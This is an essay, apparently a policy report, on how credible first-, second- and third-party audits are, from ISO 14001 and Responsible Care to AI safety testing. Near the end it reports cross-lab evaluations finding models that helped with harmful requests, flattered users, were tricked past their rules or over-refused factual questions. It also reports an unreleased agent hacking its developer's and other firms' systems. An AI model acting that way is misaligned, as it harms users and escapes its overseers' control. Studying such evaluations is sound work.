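Club theorists give reasons for the usual ranking of monitors, from first party as the least credible to third party as the most. Self-monitoring leaves outsiders with the same unsupported claim that the club was meant to replace. ISO allows firms to audit themselves against ISO 14001 and declare that they comply, but it strongly encourages them to get a third-party audit. The regulators and plant managers whom Potoski and Prakash interviewed repeatedly said that the external audit helped prevent wilful shirking. Potoski and Prakash suggest that this can start a virtuous circle, in which members do more to protect the club's reputation because they believe that others are doing the same.

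A sponsor that monitors its own members has a different problem, because its incentives change once firms have decided whether to comply. Beforehand, it wants them to believe that it will inspect often and expel every firm that cheats. Once they have all complied, it is tempted to inspect less, like the agency in Kaplow and Shavell's scheme. If it does catch a member cheating, it may prefer to negotiate rather than expel it. Firms that foresee this won't believe the original threat. Van 't Veld and Kotchen note that a sponsor can make its threat believable by handing the inspections to an outside auditor, but only if the sponsor can't pressure the auditor to be lenient.

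The sponsor can also weaken the standards themselves. Reputations change slowly, so a club known for strict rules could relax them and still benefit from its reputation for some time. Potoski and Prakash think that audiences might be especially suspicious of industry associations doing this. Firms, by contrast, worry that the sponsor, particularly if it is a campaign group, could tighten the rules after they have spent heavily on joining, knowing that they would find it expensive to leave.

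Potoski and Prakash describe several ways for a club's sponsors to limit their own discretion. The Sustainable Forestry Initiative, a programme founded by the American timber industry, had an external review board of 18 independent experts. ISO changes a standard only if two-thirds of the members that took part in developing it and three-quarters of all voting members approve. A club can also submit to a club for clubs, such as the ISEAL Alliance, which publishes a code of good practice for organisations that set social and environmental standards. These measures mostly protect the written rules, so the club still needs someone to check that members follow them.

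### Strict rules or many members

Strict rules and frequent audits make a label more informative but also make membership more expensive, so fewer firms join. Suppose one club persuades 50 factories to cut their pollution by 40 tonnes each, and another persuades 500 factories to cut theirs by 5 tonnes each. The laxer club removes more pollution in total, 2,500 tonnes against 2,000. A club can also grow too large for its label to mean much, because a label that every firm carries doesn't help anyone find the cleaner ones. Some programmes get around this by offering grades, such as LEED's certified, silver, gold and platinum levels for green buildings.

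The US Environmental Protection Agency has run clubs at both ends of this range, and *Government Clubs* (Coglianese and Nash, 2008) compares them. The agency's 33/50 programme, launched in 1991, aimed to cut national releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33 per cent and then by 50 per cent. About 1,300 facilities joined. A company only had to send a short letter promising to reduce its releases of at least one of the chemicals by any amount, and it then received a certificate signed by the head of the agency. Up to 40 per cent of the companies received certificates even though the agency couldn't quantify their promises, and it never checked whether individual companies kept them.

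Reported releases of the 17 chemicals fell by 55 per cent between 1988 and 1995, but this is weak evidence that a club can succeed without monitoring or enforcement. Of that reduction, 28 per cent came before the programme began, and about a fifth came from a single solvent that governments were banning because it damaged the ozone layer. The national figures could have reached the target even if the companies with certificates had done nothing.

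Performance Track, a later programme, screened applicants much more carefully. It also offered more benefits, including lower priority for routine inspections and lighter paperwork. After eight years it had about 550 facilities, roughly a tenth as many as ISO 14001 had in the United States, even though the two had similar requirements and ISO 14001 promised no regulatory relief.

Coglianese and Nash found the same pattern across the agency's clubs. Those that offered the largest rewards had the fewest members. They attribute this to politics. A regulator that does favours for the companies it polices risks a scandal if one turns out to be a polluter, so it adds demanding entry requirements whenever the reward is substantial. For many firms, the reward then isn't worth the trouble.

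### Government, industry or campaigners?

van 't Veld and Kotchen use their model to ask which sponsor would run the best club. Firms in the model are identical, and each can make an ordinary product or a greener one that costs more. Customers pay extra for the green product because they enjoy owning it or think it healthier. They pay nothing for the cleaner air it brings to everyone, since they would breathe that air anyway. The club's running costs per member fall at first, as more firms share them, and rise once the club becomes hard to manage.

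If a club must admit every firm that meets its standard, firms keep joining until rising costs have used up the whole gain from membership. This matters because the sponsors want different things:

- An environmental group wants the greatest total environmental benefit, so it runs a large club with a strict standard.
- A government wants the greatest benefit to society as a whole, including firms and customers. If it must admit everyone and can't use taxes or subsidies, though, competition for places removes the private gains. Only the environmental benefit is left to maximise, so it ends up with the same club as the environmental group.
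- An industry association wants the highest profit per member. If competition law forces it to admit everyone, no profit remains and it has no reason to start a club. If it can turn firms away, it runs a smaller club with a laxer standard.

The industry club is never the best one for society. But when the environmental benefit is small, a government that would have to admit everyone to its own club would still prefer the industry club, because it preserves some of the private gains.

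These results assume that the club catches every cheat. If it doesn't, members stay honest only when membership is profitable enough that they won't risk losing it, and membership in a crowded club may not be. Suppose that inspectors catch half of all cheats each year and that firms value next year's profit half as much as this year's. If the label is worth $10 million and compliance costs $4 million, the rule for honesty requires a yearly profit of at least $2 million. The club can therefore grow only until its running costs reach $4 million per member.

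Whether growth stops there depends on whether customers learn about expulsions. If they never do, firms keep joining past that point because a cheat can still make money. Honest membership is then worth too little to protect, and everyone cheats. Customers who understand this won't pay for the label at all, so a club that can't limit its numbers has to catch every cheat. If customers learn about expulsions immediately, growth stops at the right point because firms can see that further entry would set off cheating, public expulsions and a collapse in sales.

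When expulsions are public, a government or industry sponsor may deliberately let some cheats escape, even if perfect monitoring would cost nothing extra. Weaker monitoring means that members need a larger profit to stay honest, which keeps the club small and stops new entrants from using up all the gains. A government would do this only if the environmental benefit were modest, since otherwise it would want a larger club. An environmental group can refuse new members, so it relaxes its monitoring only when inspections are expensive, and it spends the savings on a larger and stricter club.

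So patchy inspection doesn't prove that a club is a sham, and publicity about expulsions can partly replace inspection. But the model includes only one club, whereas in forestry the industry's programme competes with the Forest Stewardship Council, which campaign groups founded. The model also assumes that customers know how closely the club monitors its members, when they may know little more than the logo.

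### Norms and the threat of regulation

Some scholars think that club theory exaggerates the need for monitoring and enforcement. On the sociological view, firms in an industry share norms, and their managers meet, compare methods and care what their peers think. A programme works by teaching members good practice and making it embarrassing to fall short. The United Nations Global Compact, which asks companies to commit to principles of corporate responsibility, is one such learning network.

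The earlier arithmetic can accommodate this view. If the shame and lost standing from shirking are as bad for a manager as losing $3 million, the required chance of exposure falls from 0.4 to 0.1, and at $4 million the member complies without any monitoring. Some shirking also comes from ignorance, especially in small firms that join because a customer insisted, and these firms need instruction more than a threat of exposure.

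Potoski and Prakash accept that professional networks spread good practice, but treat whether norms are enough as an empirical question. One discouraging case is the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, which Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) found had no discernible effect on members' environmental performance. Even where norms work, outsiders can't easily tell which firms feel bound by them, so they may need an audit to trust a firm that would behave well without one.

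A more cynical view is that firms form clubs to head off regulation, since legislators may not pass a law if they believe an industry is policing itself. Governments can also use clubs to avoid regulating, and Potoski and Prakash cite the voluntary climate programmes that George W. Bush's administration set up in place of mandatory rules. They agree that several programmes are "greenwashes" that require nothing of their members. But this view can't explain why campaign groups that often criticise companies have founded clubs of their own, and a programme that began as a way to avoid regulation may later become serious. For instance, after campaigners attacked the Sustainable Forestry Initiative, the industry tightened its standards, although the campaigners were still not satisfied.

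The motive affects how well the swords work. When a law fails to pass, every firm in the industry benefits, including those outside the club, so an expelled member keeps that benefit. Suppose that $7 million of the $10 million comes from avoiding regulation and only $3 million from the label. An exposed shirker then loses at most $3 million, which is less than the $4 million it saves, so it would shirk even if exposure were certain. Monitoring could still deter it if a scandal would lead legislators to reconsider the law, or if expulsion also meant losing something else it valued, such as its place in the trade association.

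## Do programmes with third-party audits earn more trust and better results?

Club theory predicts that a programme will change its members' behaviour more if outsiders audit them than if it takes their word. Most of the evidence comes from ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, and from Responsible Care, a programme the American chemical industry set up for itself. Responsible Care comes closest to an experiment, because it relied on self-assessment for about fifteen years and then made third-party certification compulsory.

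### ISO 14001 and obeying the law

Potoski and Prakash (2005) tested whether ISO 14001 makes plants more likely to obey the law. They studied 3,709 American facilities classed as major sources of air pollution, of which 151 (4 per cent) were certified by December 2001. For each facility, they calculated the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which regulators listed it as out of compliance with clean-air rules. This measure is fairly solid because government officials decide whether to list a facility, usually after a formal warning and several further steps.

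Certified facilities spent 11.4 per cent of the time out of compliance and uncertified ones 12.5 per cent, a difference of about four days a year. The paper also gives 11.4 per cent as the average for all 3,709 facilities, which doesn't fit with these figures, so the raw gap is a little uncertain. The comparison could also mislead in either direction. Well-run plants might join because the rules require little change from them, which would make the programme look more effective than it is, while plants in trouble might join to repair their standing with regulators, which would make it look less effective.

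Potoski and Prakash dealt with this problem in two steps. They first estimated how likely each facility was to join, given its size, emissions, past record, inspections and neighbourhood. Facilities with middling records were the most likely to join, and frequent inspections also made joining more likely. A facility that joined despite a low estimated likelihood presumably had some reason that the data don't show. The researchers then compared how long members and non-members were out of compliance, adjusting for such hidden reasons, which were associated with worse compliance.

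After this adjustment, certification reduced the time out of compliance by about 7 percentage points, or 25 days a year. The model implies that the certified facilities would have spent roughly 19 per cent of their time in breach without certification. Only about a seventh of the estimated benefit is visible in the raw figures, and the rest depends on the model being right about what would have happened otherwise. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 4 to 52 days a year.

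The study can't show that the audits produced the gain, because a facility that joins ISO 14001 also reviews its environmental practices, writes an action plan and assigns responsibility for carrying it out. Potoski and Prakash conjecture that the audits deter deliberate violations while the management system prevents accidental ones, but they say they have no direct evidence for why the programme works. They also lacked data on which other voluntary programmes the facilities had joined, and they don't claim that ISO 14001 would work as well under weaker government regulation. In a companion study of more than 3,000 facilities, they found that certified plants also cut their emissions more than uncertified ones, but that result doesn't separate the effect of the audits from the rest of the programme either.

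A better way to isolate the effect of certification is to compare plants that all have environmental management systems, only some of which are certified. *Why Do Standardized ISO 14001 Environmental Management Systems Lead to Heterogeneous Environmental Outcomes?* (Yin and Schmeidler, 2009) lists six such studies. Two found that certified systems did more for the environment, and four found that certification added little. One of the four, Jiang and Bansal (2003), concluded that certification gave a plant little extra "except for external recognition, credibility and procedural legitimacy". If so, certification made plants more trusted without doing much to improve their environmental performance.

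Yin and Schmeidler think the findings conflict because facilities with the same certificate can apply the standard very differently. In their survey of American certificate holders, some had built the standard into their daily work much more than others. Facilities that had integrated it more fully were more likely to report environmental improvements and to credit the certificate for them. The facilities were describing their own progress, so this is partly first-party evidence about a third-party audit.

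### Responsible Care without outside audits

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. The industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded with the Responsible Care programme and made it a condition of membership.

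The programme had more than 100 management practices but set no level for emissions. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could in principle expel companies that ignored the rules, but it never did, and one of its board members described the approach as gentle, with no force behind it.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity and compared them with the level expected for a plant of its size and industry. Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members of Responsible Care. Members also improved more slowly than non-members, although this difference was no longer statistically significant after controlling for fixed differences between firms or plants. The industry as a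 whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, so a member could truthfully advertise a large reduction while improving less than its competitors.

*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) re-examined the question with 3,278 plants and data up to 2001. It found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase cancelled about four years of progress.

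To estimate the effect of joining Responsible Care, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger needed something that pushed a company into the programme without directly changing pollution at the plant they were measuring. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier version of their study, gives the example of Dow Chemical. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, Dow may find it cheaper or more useful to join Responsible Care, which also makes its Louisiana plant a member. The pressure in New Jersey gives Dow no direct reason to reduce pollution in Louisiana, so any change there should come from membership. The method would fail if Dow used what it learned in New Jersey to clean up the Louisiana plant as well.

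All these studies use figures that plants reported to the Toxics Release Inventory. King and Lenox acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

Self-assessment seems to have worked much better for safety. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants between 1988 and 2001, a fall of 69 per cent. A second estimate, from matching members with similar non-members, was only 0.66 accidents. Both estimates show fewer accidents among members, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

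Club theory can explain why the same companies might neglect pollution but take safety seriously. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment, injures its workers and is hard to hide, whereas neighbours bear most of the harm from extra emissions and may never notice them. A company therefore has less to gain by shirking on safety and is more likely to be caught if it does. If this explanation is right, self-assessment can be enough where a firm would suffer from its own failure, and outsiders most need an audit where the harm would fall on others.

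Members were not very open with outsiders either. In 1992, the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign organisation, asked 192 member facilities nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that 58 per cent responded, and only 17 per cent of those answered every question. The group repeated the survey in 1998, after the association had introduced voluntary reviews by other companies in the industry, and found that only a quarter of facilities were willing and able to share the required information.

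### When outside audits became compulsory

King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation might need sanctions imposed by "informed outsiders", and suggested third-party certifiers could fill this role. In 2002, the association adopted a similar approach. From 2005, members had to have their headquarters and a sample of their plants audited by accredited outside firms. All members had to finish these audits by the end of 2007 and renew their certificates every three years.

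*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) studied emissions at 821 chemical plants between 1996 and 2010. It used a difference-in-differences method, comparing the change at member plants after 2005 with the change at plants outside the programme. If both groups improve at the same rate, something other than the new audits probably explains the improvement. The study found no statistically discernible average effect of certification on emissions, and the result held under several models.

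Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in a draft of the same paper, show how easily a simple comparison could have led to a more favourable conclusion. After certification began, the gap in emissions between members and non-members narrowed by a highly significant 58,000 pounds per plant. But member plants emitted more to start with. If a typical member emits 200,000 pounds and a typical non-member 100,000, and both cut their emissions by 30 per cent, the gap shrinks from 100,000 pounds to 70,000 without certification having any effect. In percentage terms, members had on average not improved any faster than non-members. There was some sign of a benefit in 2009 and 2010, so the audits may have needed longer to work, but those years also followed a financial crisis that could have affected the two groups differently.

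The American Chemistry Council, an industry group, reports in *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) that nearly 1,200 member facilities undergo third-party audits, and that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6 per cent since 2017. Without figures for similar plants outside the programme, nobody can tell how much of that reduction is due to the audits.

Certification doesn't seem to have reduced accidents either. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) compared 1,136 facilities before and after certification began and found no significant effect on how often accidents happened or how severe they were. The study could have missed a real effect, however, because serious accidents are rare. The 2014 version covered 1,460 facilities over 16 years and contained only 150 accidents.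 At the average rate for members, its 445 member facilities would have had about 22 accidents in the six years after certification began. If the audits had prevented a quarter of them, about 16 would have remained, a difference that chance alone could easily produce.

There are several possible reasons why the audits had so little measurable effect:

- **The certificate covered management more than results.** A company had to have a management system and show progress, but no rule required it to reach a particular level of emissions. An honest and thorough auditor could therefore certify a heavily polluting plant.
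- **The law had caught up.** By 2002, government rules covered 75 per cent of the programme's original activities, compared with 13 per cent in 1988, so there was less left for a voluntary programme to improve.
- **Expulsion was still an empty threat.** Nobody had ever lost membership for breaking the rules, so members may not have expected a bad audit to cost them much.
- **Better counting may have hidden real improvement.** If auditors led plants to measure their emissions more fully, reported emissions could have stayed level while actual emissions fell.

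Audits might also have made the programme's label more informative without making any plant cleaner, if some careless companies left to avoid them. These comparisons would miss that effect because the 2013 draft left out plants that moved in or out of the programme and counted companies as members after 2005 only if they had obtained certificates. The researchers also had to guess who belonged to the programme between 2002 and 2004, because the association refused repeated requests for its membership records.

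Even so, the result makes it harder to credit audits for the gains some researchers found under ISO 14001. Responsible Care modelled its certification on ISO 14001 and let companies earn both certificates through a single process. A plant joining ISO 14001 chooses to be audited and often adopts a new management system too, whereas Responsible Care imposed audits on existing members that had, at least on paper, followed its codes for years. Responsible Care should therefore have been a good place to see whether outside audits alone make plants cleaner.

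### Comparing other programmes

Several other programmes that did not check members' claims also have disappointing records. Sustainable Slopes, run by the American ski industry, relied on resorts to monitor themselves. Vidovic and colleagues cite research by Rivera, de Leon and Koerber (2006), who found that taking part was not associated with better environmental performance. Potoski and Prakash cite a similar finding that electric utilities which promised the US government they would reduce their carbon dioxide emissions cut them no more than utilities that made no promise.

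| Programme | Who checked members | What researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, to 2001 | Mainly the members themselves | No improvement in pollution, or an increase; fewer accidents |
| Responsible Care, 2005–2010 | Accredited outside auditors | No detectable further change in emissions or accidents |
| Sustainable Slopes | The members themselves | No better than non-participants |
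| 33/50 | Nobody checked individual promises | Conflicting results on toxic releases |
| ISO 14001 | Outside auditors, for certified plants | Better compliance and lower emissions in some studies, little or no benefit in others |

The audited programmes look somewhat better overall than the unaudited ones, but the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of audits. A ski resort faces different costs and pressures from a chemical plant. The programmes also have different sponsors, rules and rewards, and a sponsor that pays for outside audits may take the rest of its programme more seriously too. The change in Responsible Care avoids most of these problems because it happened within a single programme, and audits made no detectable difference there.

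Darnall, Ji and Potoski (2014), in *The Institutional Design of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, compared the rules of more than 400 programmes around the world. They found large differences in quality and two ways for a programme to mislead. A programme with demanding standards but weak monitoring lets its members shirk, while one with weak standards can claim to achieve as much as its stricter competitors. The study did not measure how much pollution any of these programmes prevented. But it warns that outsiders, especially consumers, find it hard to tell good programmes from bad ones. If that's right, a programme may gain little extra trust by paying for better audits.

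### Do audiences trust audited labels more?

Environmental claims can make some shoppers more likely to buy a product. In an experiment described in Potoski and Prakash's review of green clubs, Hainmueller and Hiscox (2012) told shoppers that certain clothes came from a programme to reduce water pollution. Women became more likely to buy them, but the information had no effect on men or on customers at outlet stores. The experiment doesn't show whether buyers cared who had checked the claim. Testing that would require showing shoppers the same claim with and without an outside audit.

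Regulators know more about these programmes and seem to treat certificates with some caution. Jeff Smoller, an official at Wisconsin's environmental agency, told Potoski and Prakash that ISO 14001 was the "gold standard" among programmes based on management systems, but that very few regulators would give certified plants an automatic pass. A plant manager told them that the local newspaper ran a favourable article when the plant was certified, but had given more prominent coverage to an earlier award for preventing pollution.

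Unaudited programmes can also earn goodwill from regulators. The Environmental Protection Agency promised no special treatment to companies that joined its 33/50 programme. Yet Innes and Sam (2008), also cited in the review, found that inspection rates fell by 6.6 per cent for participants and rose by 8 per cent for other firms. Inspectors may have had other reasons to visit participants less often, but if membership was the reason, companies benefited from a pledge that nobody had verified.

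Responsible Care may have improved the chemical industry's standing well before the programme had outside audits. When one chemical company has an accident, people may blame the others as well. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that this harm to other companies grew after a major industry crisis and shrank after the industry formed its self-regulatory body, possibly because outsiders took the programme as a sign that other companies were more careful than the one that had the accident. They may have been right about safety, given the fall in accidents that Finger and Gamper-Rabindran found, but membership was not a sign of lower pollution.

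A third-party label can mislead in the same way if people misunderstand what the auditor checked. Honda once boasted on its website that its major plants met "the toughest international environmental management standards", a reference to ISO 14001. A customer could easily take this to mean that the plants were unusually clean, but ISO 14001 sets no limits on pollution.

Outsiders should give a certificate more weight the harder it is for dirtier plants to get one than for cleaner plants. Suppose that half of 1,000 plants are cleaner than average for their industry, and that 80 per cent of the cleaner plants and 60 per cent of the dirtier ones could pass an audit of their management systems. If every plant applies, 400 cleaner plants and 300 dirtier ones get certificates. A certificate then raises the chance that a plant is one of the cleaner ones from 50 to only 57 per cent, even if every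 auditor is honest and competent. To raise it to 80 per cent without failing more of the cleaner plants, the audit would have to reject 80 per cent of the dirtier ones, which probably means measuring emissions.

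## How credible is an audit by a customer, an insurer, a rival or a trade association?

Second-party auditors such as customers and insurers have a financial reason to inspect carefully. A carmaker that fits faulty brakes can lose a lot of money, as can an insurer that covers the resulting accidents, whereas a certifier that wrongly passes a dirty plant may lose nothing. Second-party auditors also often have a contract that gives them access to the site. But they answer to their own shareholders or members rather than to the public, and they can keep their findings private. Their audits therefore usually rank above a company's report on itself and below a third party's audit in credibility.

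### What the auditor has to lose

A second party that finds a breach has a financial reason to act on it if

*hL* > *C*,

where *L* is what the auditor would lose if the breach led to harm, *h* is the chance of that happening, and *C* is what acting would cost the auditor.

Say a carmaker's engineers visit a brake factory and find a flaw with a 20 per cent chance of forcing a $50 million recall. Ignoring the flaw would cost $10 million on average and changing suppliers would cost only $2 million, so the carmaker will demand a repair and leave if it doesn't get one. On the same visit, the engineers see the factory emptying solvent into a river. The carmaker has a 5 per cent chance of losing $1 million in sales because a newspaper connects it with the pollution. Staying silent costs it only $50,000 on average, so it has little reason to risk a quarrel with its supplier. An outsider can therefore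 put some trust in the carmaker's approval of the brakes, but that approval isn't evidence that the factory disposes of its waste properly.

So *r*, the chance that an auditor reports a breach it has seen, can be high for one kind of breach and low for another in the same audit. Even with the brakes, the carmaker would rather have them fixed quietly than announce that it has been selling cars with bad ones.

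### Customers

Clothing and shoe brands have audited their suppliers' factories for decades. Shoppers can't tell from a shoe what conditions it was made in, so the main risk to a brand from poor conditions is a scandal. Locke, Qin and Brause (2006), in *Does Monitoring Improve Labor Standards?*, studied factory audits at more than 800 Nike suppliers in 51 countries. The published version covers 1998 to 2005 and concludes that monitoring alone produced only limited results, despite Nike's substantial effort and investment. Nike had no obvious reason to make its own programme look ineffective, so this result is easier to believe than a flattering one would have been.

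Working conditions improved more at factories where Nike combined monitoring with help in scheduling work and raising quality. Those factories may have been better run to begin with, so the help may not account for the whole difference. Still, a factory that can't schedule its orders will probably keep breaking overtime limits however often inspectors visit, because an audit can find the breach without helping the factory fix its scheduling.

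Miles Brundage, who led the work on *Frontier AI Auditing*, suggests in The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* that large business customers might also require an audit before they rely on a model for critical work. These customers would probably care most about their own risks. A bank, for example, wants to know whether a chatbot leaks account details or gives clients wrong figures. It has less reason to check whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, since the bank has no more to lose from that than anyone else.

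Customers would also find it hard to use their bargaining power. Businesses spent an estimated $37 billion on generative AI in 2025, according to Fathom's *The Missing Layer*, so together they could demand a great deal. But a single customer that commissioned a thorough audit would bear the whole cost and share the benefit with every other customer.

Governments are large customers with a duty to the public, and Brundage and colleagues want them to include audit requirements in their purchasing, with especially strong ones for health and defence. But a contractual requirement isn't the same as an audit. A US government memo, M-26-04, requires federal agencies to ensure that the models they use are accurate, truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Forum AI's *AI Companies Can't Grade Their Own Homework* points out that agencies which rely on vendors' own evaluations to meet this duty still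 depend on self-certification.

A customer may also own part of its supplier. Microsoft sells AI services to banks, hospitals and governments, and it holds about 27 per cent of OpenAI. Ehsan (2026) puts the value of that stake at about $135 billion in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*. If Microsoft found and published a serious breach at OpenAI, and OpenAI's value fell by a tenth as a result, Microsoft's stake would lose about $13.5 billion. A stake that large might give Microsoft's auditors access that other customers don't get, but it also gives Microsoft a strong reason not to disclose what they find.

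### Rivals

A competing AI developer knows much more than a bank about how to test a model, but it may win customers by publishing a rival's bad results. Readers should therefore discount its criticism somewhat and take its praise more seriously. That advice fails if the two companies test each other leniently, which is tempting when each holds test results on the other.

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's publicly available models, and they released their reports on the same day in August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests. Anthropic had an AI agent play users in thousands of simulated conversations and looked for signs that a model would help with crimes, flatter its users or act against instructions.

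Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as or better than its own models overall, though o4-mini did worse on some measures. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with clearly harmful requests, including advice on planning terrorist attacks, and a simple direct request was usually enough. OpenAI (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude models slightly outperformed its own best model at putting a developer's instructions above a user's. The Claude models were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting attempts to trick them into breaking their rules, and they refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the time on one set of factual questions.

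Both companies thus published findings that made a competitor look better than themselves, which counts against the suspicion that either was simply advertising. They also exchanged results before publication to avoid misunderstandings. This was a sensible way to catch errors, but it would have given either company a chance to press for softer wording. The two reports contain no sign that this happened, and the criticism of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 is blunt.

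The exercise had less to do with compliance. Both companies tested the models through interfaces available to any paying developer, with some safety filters relaxed. Bowman and colleagues could not use tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning. Their tools were built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes in using them in about 6 per cent of their transcripts. Neither company inspected the other's records, interviewed its staff or checked whether it had followed its safety framework. In Cihon and colleagues' terms, the tests covered credence attributes, which an outsider can measure given time, but not Potemkin attributes. The models were also already on sale, so their release did not depend on the results.

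Even this limited access depends on goodwill between competitors. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that Anthropic had barred OpenAI from its tools earlier that August, after OpenAI's programmers allegedly breached Anthropic's terms by using Claude while building new GPT models. Bowman and colleagues expect joint exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing because they take so much organising, and they think publishing the tests for others to use would have a wider reach.

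In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic negotiated a formal agreement to test each other's models. AzerNEWS's *OpenAI said to have been nearing AI deal with Anthropic* reports the proposed terms, citing one unnamed person with knowledge of the talks. Each company would get access to the other's commercial models, but not its unreleased ones, and would keep none of the other's data. In July, an unreleased OpenAI agent spent four days hacking into OpenAI's own systems and those of other companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face, according to SBS's *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, a South Korean news report. The agreement would not have covered that agent. It is unclear whether the companies signed the agreement, though Ehsan cites a podcast's account that they abandoned it for unknown reasons.

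Ehsan suggests several reasons a company's lawyers might object to testing by a rival. The tester learns where a competitor's model fails, which is normally a trade secret, and can use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation. A rival's written warning could also become evidence in court if the company released the model anyway and it caused harm. The first company to accept such testing takes on a legal risk that others can avoid by refusing, so Ehsan doubts that the practice can stay voluntary.

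Competition law may also hinder audits between rivals. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has worried that cooperation between leading developers could violate it, and in September 2026 subscribers filed a class action over the industry's talk of slowing down together. OpenAI's policy chief told reporters that safety work with Anthropic and Google needed no antitrust waiver, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Two US senators have nevertheless proposed a narrow antitrust exemption for sharing information about certain risks, such as loss of control over AI systems and biological threats.

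### Trade associations

A trade association can spread the cost of auditing over its members and require them to cooperate. But the members share a reputation, so publishing one member's breach harms all of them now, even though it may deter the others from cheating later.

Suppose a trade association finds a serious breach at one member. Announcing it would cost the industry $200 million in lost trust. If the association keeps quiet and the breach leaks, the industry looks complicit and loses $500 million. With a 10 per cent chance of a leak, silence costs $50 million on average, so the association will prefer a private reprimand. Announcing the breach costs less only if the chance of a leak is above 40 per cent. An association that reasons this way will mostly expose members whom journalists or regulators were about to expose. The chemical industry's association never expelled a member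 for ignoring its Responsible Care rules, which is consistent with this pattern.

The closest AI proposal came in July 2026 from Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. His Standards Body would test frontier models for up to thirty days before release and would probably get most of its money from the industry. It is modeled on FINRA, through which American brokerages regulate themselves. Tech Trenches' *The AI Regulator Funded by the Labs It Inspects*, a critical blog post, reports that $958.8 million of FINRA's $1.62 billion operating revenue in 2024 came from regulatory fees paid by member firms. It also cites the law professor Andrew Tuch, who read every FINRA disciplinary case from 2008 to 2013 and found eighteen investment bankers sanctioned, none for advising on a public merger or a registered share offering.

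A low count could mean that few bankers broke the rules, though Tuch considered it a failure of self-regulation. FINRA is also stronger than an ordinary trade association, since brokerages can't escape its rules by resigning. Hassabis wants independent experts rather than company executives on the board, which would help if they could publish findings that members disliked. But the first tests would be drawn up in consultation with the developers, and Hassabis doesn't say when the body would have secret tests of its own.

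Another way to change competitors' behaviour is to make them pay for one another's disasters. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a proposal to do this, which would give each developer a direct financial reason to watch the others. Developers might then form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, as many large American law firms have done despite competing for clients. If a developer had to pay a tenth of the bill for a rival's $10 billion accident, it would lose $1 billion, so it might inspect that rival rigorously. But it would save the $1 billion if nobody could prove the rival was to blame, so it might also be reluctant to disclose evidence of the rival's fault.

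### The case for compulsory insurance

A commercial insurer has a similar stake but does not compete with its client. In August 2026, the Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposed requiring developers to carry liability insurance, so that whoever judges their safety has its own capital at risk. The essay criticises the alternative of independent verification organisations, private bodies that governments would license to certify AI developers, because developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them.

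If a policy pays up to $500 million and a careful developer has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a loss that size, the insurer must charge at least $5 million a year. For a careless developer with a 4 per cent chance, it must charge at least $20 million. An insurer that mistakes the careless developer for the careful one loses $15 million a year on average, so it has good reason to inspect before setting a price. The careless developer can save up to $15 million a year by becoming careful.

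Fire insurance is the favourite precedent for audits by insurers. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist describe the Philadelphia Contributionship, a mutual insurer founded by Benjamin Franklin in 1752 that encouraged brick construction and fire prevention. The Institute for Law and AI explains in a post that an insurer might care more about fire prevention than the homeowner does, because a fire-resistant house also protects its neighbours and an insurer that covers the whole street gains from that protection. Trout and colleagues have a stake in the argument, since Kvist runs the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that Upstarts Media describes as combining certification with insurance.

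But insurers cover legal liability, and a developer can cause harm without being liable for it. According to Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, current American law generally requires a victim to prove that the developer failed to take a well-established precaution that would have prevented the harm. If victims of a $1 billion accident have a one in ten chance of proving this, the insurer prices it as a $100 million accident.

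Insurers also need to know what they are insuring. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that they can't tell which models their clients run or whether clients have the safety controls they claim. It adds that cyber insurance took about twenty years to mature and that insurers never developed a way to verify such controls. A Lawfare article uses the same history to argue that liability insurers are unlikely to price AI risks in ways that make companies safer.

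### Rare disasters

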